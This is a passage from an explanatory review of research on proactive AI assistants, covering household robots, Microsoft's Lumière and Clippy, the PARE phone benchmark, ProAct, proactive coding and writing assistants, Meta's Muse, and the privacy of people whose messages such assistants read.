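With STREAK, the adaptive resident did about 2.6 times as much work as with no robot. In the test on recorded days, STREAK had scored higher than SLaTe-PRO, the other earlier robot, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 against 0.63. With the adaptive resident, STREAK scored 0.002 and SLaTe-PRO scored 0.22.

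About a quarter of GAP's moves for the adaptive resident prepared for goals that hadn't begun. Of these, 53% were useful, compared with 62% of its moves for current goals. If a wrong move sets the resident back as much as a useful one helps, both kinds are worth making. With the tea example's payoffs of +2 for a useful move and −5 for a wrong one, a move has to be useful more than 71% of the time, so GAP should have made fewer moves.

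GAP did worse when the robot learned from a record that left out the moves the resident had rejected. With the scripted resident, it saved 14.3 percentage points less and disrupted 19.1 points more than when it learned from the full record. The researchers suggest that, without the mistakes, the record no longer resembled the home in which the robot had to work.

### Whether the gains hold up with people

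The studies measure different kinds of benefit, and a helper can do well on one and badly on another. The *Watch-And-Help* planner saved time on combined tasks but caused more of them to fail. The Minecraft study counted the blocks people placed and broke, but didn't measure the effort of watching the helper. People worked faster with help from Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, but tended to prefer the slower method.

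Patel and Chernova report saved and disrupted actions separately because how bad a disruption is depends on the person and the task. For the adaptive resident, GAP's benefit disappears if each disruption takes as much extra effort as 1.5 ordinary actions (17.7 / 11.7). Looking for a bowl in the wrong cupboard could easily take that much. For the scripted resident, the break-even point is about 3 actions.

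The household studies found no clear sign that gains measured with simulated partners shrink with real people. MindZero's speedup was almost the same with both, and Gemini's was higher with people. The large drop came earlier, when the habit-based robots went from tests on recorded days to tests with a simulated resident who could react.

The human studies were too small to rule out a drop. MindZero's average speedup with 12 people had a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 32%. The participants were also easier to help than most residents. They controlled a character on a screen and worked towards a goal the researchers had given them, so they had no habits in that home and little reason to mind the helper moving things.

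Habit-based help most needs further testing. Patel and Chernova tested it only on simulated residents, whose goals stayed fixed whatever the robot did. A person who finds breakfast on the table might use the spare time to cook something else, and the robot couldn't use its record of past mornings to predict what.

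## Software assistants that act without being asked

A program on someone's computer can record every click and keystroke without a camera, which makes inferring the person's goal easier in one respect than it is for a household robot. The program still has to work out what the person is trying to do, and a wrong offer of help can interrupt someone who is concentrating.

Microsoft researchers started working on this problem in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the resulting prototype, which monitored people as they used Excel and offered advice.

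### Advice from the next room

The researchers first tested whether human experts could infer what help a user needed. People with different levels of skill worked on spreadsheet tasks and believed that an experimental help system was tracking them. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the participants' screens but didn't know what the tasks were.

The experts could work out people's goals, but they were usually unsure of them. Users took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and often began experimenting with the features the experts had mentioned. This made the experts think they had guessed correctly, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice, they learned to avoid this by offering less advice, breaking it into small steps and starting with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

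These sessions also revealed signs that someone needs help, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing the last action. Lumière used a Bayesian network to combine such signs with the user's skill and the difficulty of the task.

Suppose a user would welcome help 10% of the time. They pause 60% of the time when they would welcome help and 20% of the time when they wouldn't, since they may just be thinking. A pause then raises the probability that help is welcome from 10% to 25%. If the user has also just searched through the menus, which they do 50% of the time when they would welcome help and 5% of the time when they wouldn't, the probability rises to 77%.

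A menu search means less once the user has moved on. Lumière therefore let the weight of each observation fade, in some cases with a half-life that experts estimated as a number of user actions. With a half-life of five actions, the likelihood of a search that happened n actions ago is:

likelihood = P(no search) + (P(search) − P(no search)) × ½^(n/5)

After five actions, this is 0.5 whether or not the user would welcome help, so the search no longer counts as evidence and the probability that the user would welcome help falls back to 0.25.

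The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. It kept a record of each user's skills and combined their actions with the words of any question they typed. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold the user had chosen, it opened a small window with advice. Horvitz and colleagues don't report a test of whether the prototype made people more productive.

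### What the Office Assistant left out

In January 1997, Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated character based on this research. It could reason about thousands of goals in each program, but it lacked many of the prototype's features. It kept no record of the user's skills and considered only a few simple, recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. It also left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the results of its Bayesian inference appeared only when the user asked.

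*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Office Assistant, better known as Clippy, as an early proactive assistant that gave people a poor experience. The product didn't use Lumière's estimate of whether people wanted help, so that estimate didn't cause any interruptions, and Clippy's reputation is weak evidence against Lumière's approach.

### Proposing tasks on a simulated phone

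Lumière's designers had to model each problem by hand. A language model can read an email and suggest what the recipient may need to do, so researchers now mostly build proactive assistants from language models.

Proactive Agent (Lu et al., 2024), an early test, represented both the user's activities and the assistant's proposals as written descriptions. Neither the user nor the assistant operated any software, so the test could show whether a proposal sounded useful but not whether the help worked.

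*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced PARE, a more realistic test environment that simulates a phone with working apps. In one example, a user with a half-finished shopping list gets a text from a roommate saying they are out of soap. A proactive assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, plays the user. It has to move through the apps one screen at a time, as a person would. To send a message, for example, it opens the messaging app, finds the conversation, opens it and then writes. The assistant can call any function of any app directly, but only when it has permission. It works in two parts:

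1. **Observe.** The first part sees what the user does and the full text of every notification. It can read information in the apps but can't change anything. At the end of each turn, it either waits or proposes a task.
2. **Execute.** If the user accepts, the second part carries out the task, using as many apps as it needs. It reports back when it has finished or found the task impossible, and the first part goes back to observing.

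The user can also reject a proposal or continue without answering, and is instructed to reject vague proposals. The researchers ran seven models four times each on 143 tasks, with at most ten turns per task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
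| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude completed the same number of tasks, but Gemini would annoy people more. In 100 turns, Claude made about three proposals that the user didn't accept, while Gemini made six and GPT-5 made eight.

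Claude completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four runs. If it had a 42% chance on every task, independently each time, it would have completed 89% at least once and only 3% all four times. Instead, it could do some tasks fairly reliably and failed 39% of them in all four runs, so its failures weren't just bad luck. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

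Many proposals came too early. The user at first neither accepted nor rejected 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's, and looked for more information instead. This can happen because the assistant reads a whole email the moment it arrives, while the user sees only the sender, the subject and the first few words. If the assistant immediately proposes a meeting, the user can't yet tell whether one is necessary. An assistant can therefore identify a need correctly but propose help too early because it doesn't account for what the user knows.

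The ranking of the models in PARE held up when the researchers used a different model to play the user. But they didn't test the assistants with real people, who get tired, do several things at once and differ in how much they trust software.

### Preparing between messages

An assistant can also prepare for a need without mentioning it. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, published in May 2026, describe ProAct, a system that works in the idle time between a user's messages:

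1. It predicts what the user may need next, based on the conversation and its memory of earlier ones, and drops predictions with a confidence below 0.6.
2. It scores each remaining need from 0 to 100 on four measures: relevance to the user, how much information is missing, how much a search would add to its memory, and timeliness. It continues only if the average is at least 60.
3. It searches for whatever its memory doesn't already cover and writes a short note with sources.
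4. It shows the user the note, saves it for a later reply, or stores it in memory without mentioning it.

In the paper's example, a user schedules a project review for the next morning. ProAct predicts that the user will need slides and gives this need four scores. They average 90, so it starts collecting progress notes and known risks.

The researchers tested ProAct in 200 scenarios with a simulated user who had a list of questions. Some questions followed naturally from others. For example, someone who learns how much their employer will add to their retirement savings may next ask how to enrol. The user skipped any question the assistant had already covered.

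ProAct reduced the average number of turns to cover all the essential questions from 8.1 to 6.9. The facts did not support 9.5% of its claims, compared with 13.2% for an assistant that only reacted. A version that searched in idle time without predicting needs took 8.0 turns, so the gain came from the predictions and not just the extra searching.

The number of needs an assistant anticipates is a poor guide to the effort it saves. ProAct anticipated 703 of 1,572 predictable needs, while a version of Lu and colleagues' method anticipated 32. Yet that version needed 7.1 turns, a reduction about 80% as large as ProAct's. It could see the full list of facts from the start, so it may have given fuller answers. Raising ProAct's search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of needs it anticipated from 25% to 43%, but didn't steadily reduce the number of turns.

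The benchmark's designers decided which needs were predictable, and real conversations are less orderly. Hu and colleagues present the results as controlled evidence and don't claim that ProAct would do as well with real users. The approach has an advantage over making proposals, because an unneeded note wastes computation but doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Unrequested help for programmers

Researchers have tested proactive software on programmers more than on most other groups, partly because an assistant can get most of the information it needs from the code editor. Chen and colleagues had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unprompted suggestions.

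Each student used one of three versions of the proactive assistant. The basic version waited until the student had been idle for 5 seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions, though it responded immediately if the code produced an error. The second version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. The persistent version reduced the gap from 20 seconds to 5 and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

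| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The tests checked whether the students' code worked. All three versions helped significantly, but fewer than half of the students who used the persistent version preferred it, and they often found it distracting. They opened more suggestions per task than students with the basic version (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 vs. 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant.

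The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from acting unprompted. The proactive assistants could read the student's code, while students using the ordinary one had to describe their problem or paste in the code. A fairer comparison would let both kinds of assistant read the code but only one kind offer help unprompted.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a programming assistant with 18 people. A proactive version helped people understand the assistant's responses faster than one that waited for prompts, but it disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. Adding a visible cursor for the assistant and discussions attached to particular lines of code reduced these problems. Some participants still felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it later.

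*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study in which fifteen professional developers used a proactive assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered advice on code quality at three kinds of moment, and the developers could open, dismiss or ignore it.

Developers opened 52% of offers that came just after they had committed their code, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history, and 46% of those that followed an unclear request to the AI. When they had just declined an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer compared those offers to advertising. Here, a refusal more often meant that developers wanted to continue without help than that they still needed it.

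The developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. But people may ask for help mostly with hard problems, whose answers take longer to read. The averages also include only code that the developers went on to accept or copy.

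Two thirds of the developers felt that the suggestions made them faster, but only 27% considered them reliable. Some wanted to call up the advice with a keyboard shortcut, while one wanted the assistant to open the chat without asking. In an earlier trial, developers had found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, so the final version showed a small notice first.

Earlier research helps explain why small notices matter. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites findings that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If an unwanted suggestion wastes 12 minutes and a useful one saves 3, the assistant has to be right 80% of the time to save as much time as it wastes. If the programmer can dismiss a notice in 10 seconds, being right about 5% of the time is enough.

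### A week of questions in the margin

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines writing, where needs are harder to infer. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with proactive "partners" for a week.

The participants designed the partners by giving each one a role, such as finding evidence, and choosing which events should trigger a check on whether to step in: a 5-second pause, the end of a sentence, or a text selection. They also described in plain language when the partner would be useful, for example when a claim lacked an example. A language model then compared these descriptions with the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing, and activated at most two partners.

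An active partner appeared as a small tag beside the text. The tag faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Clicking on it showed a sentence about what the writer seemed to be doing, followed by a question. The writer could then use the idea, discuss it, or have the partner write the text.

The system made 1,100 offers in 66 writing sessions, roughly one a minute. Writers ignored 58% of the offers, used 20% for inspiration, and responded to 22% by asking the partner to write something. They kept 84% of the text it wrote.

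| What prompted the offer | Offers | Ignored | Used for inspiration | Asked the partner to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

A pause is a poor sign that someone needs help, because a writer who is stuck and one who is thinking both stop typing. Selecting text is a better sign, but also close to a request. Participants judged the timing of an offer mainly by whether it matched what they were trying to do, and one complained about a partner that stayed silent when it could have helped.

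Most participants liked the questions because they left the decision to the writer. One said they gave "the impression that I have still everything under control". Questions worked less well when the writer didn't know enough to answer them. Another participant pointed out that an assistant has to say what is missing if the writer has never heard of it. Kaur and colleagues' "unknown unknowns" raise the same difficulty.

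On average, participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. Their overall satisfaction rose from session to session. This agrees with earlier research, which found that people usually prefer an assistant that takes little initiative at first and accept more as they get to know it (summarized in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026).

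The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people wrote better or faster. All the participants already used AI for writing at least once a week. They had told the system in advance what they would need and when, so it had to infer much less than an assistant normally does. Asking people in advance may be a good way to build an assistant, but it depends on them knowing their own weaknesses.

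Zargham and colleagues also warn that researchers have validated the usual questionnaires only for software that waits for instructions. The System Usability Scale, for instance, has no questions about whether an unrequested action came at a good time or whether the user had agreed to it. Kuo and colleagues used this scale, and Zhang and colleagues estimated scores on it from a shorter questionnaire. Their good results (73 and 83 out of 100) show that people found the software easy to use, but not that they were happy for it to act without being asked.

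### Meta's Muse

Assistants of this kind became available to more people on September 8, 2026, when Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to a person's email, calendar and health information and control them on command. Meta says Muse also learns from its conversations with the user.

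Most of the work starts with a request. In *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Schenck (2026) explains that a user might ask Muse to send an email or find a good price for something. Muse then makes its own plan and carries it out once the user authorizes it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved.

Both Muse and PARE's assistant can make suggestions unprompted, but they need permission to act. They enforce this requirement differently. PARE's observing part has no tools for changing anything, so it can't act without permission even if it misjudges the situation. Sentinel has to recognize an unapproved action to stop it, and it could miss one.

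### Reading other people's messages

An assistant can't offer to add soap to a shopping list unless it has read the roommate's message. It usually can't predict which messages will matter, so it has to read them all. The user may have agreed to this, but the roommate probably hasn't.

People who don't use such assistants can't easily avoid them, and have no way of knowing whether a message they send will reach one. If one person in ten used an assistant, and people adopted them independently, a message to a group of nine people would have a 61% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.9⁹).

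One reply is to keep the data on the user's own device. Nathani and colleagues favour this, and tested whether it is feasible with three models small enough to run on a phone. The best of them, Qwen 3 4B, completed 18.5% of the tasks, less than half as many as the leading models. But the user accepted 64% of its proposals, so it seems to have been better at finding something useful to offer than at carrying it out.

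The researchers therefore suggest, but haven't tested, having a small model on the phone observe and a larger one on a server do the work after the user accepts a proposal. Until then, the user's data would stay on the phone. Qwen's acceptance rate counts only the proposals the model made, so it doesn't show how many needs the model missed. Processing the roommate's message on the phone exposes it to fewer people, but still happens without the roommate's consent.

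Muse instead runs on Meta's servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that each user gets a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and that Meta promises to keep conversations away from advertising. Separate machines can help protect one user's data from another, but users have to trust Meta to keep its promise about advertising.

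A second reply is to delete observations soon after collecting them. This would limit the damage from a leak, but many methods for anticipating needs rely on a long memory. ProAct stores its notes and facts about the user for later conversations, and habit-based robots need weeks of records. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues' model of computer users did much worse without the step that retrieves earlier statements, though that test doesn't show how long an assistant needs to keep its data. An assistant might be able to delete the screenshots and keep only its conclusions, but a conclusion such as "is looking for another job" can be more sensitive than any one screenshot.

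The third reply is consent. PARE's assistant asks before it acts, but by then it has already read the messages that prompted its proposal. People therefore have to consent to observation earlier, when they can't know what the assistant will infer. They can limit observation by app or by time of day, but the assistant will then miss some needs.

The user studies provide little evidence about how much observation people will accept. Zhang and colleagues told participants not to enter confidential or highly sensitive information, and Kuo and colleagues didn't collect the developers' source code. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that participants formed their good opinion of the assistants during a week when less of their private information was exposed than usual.
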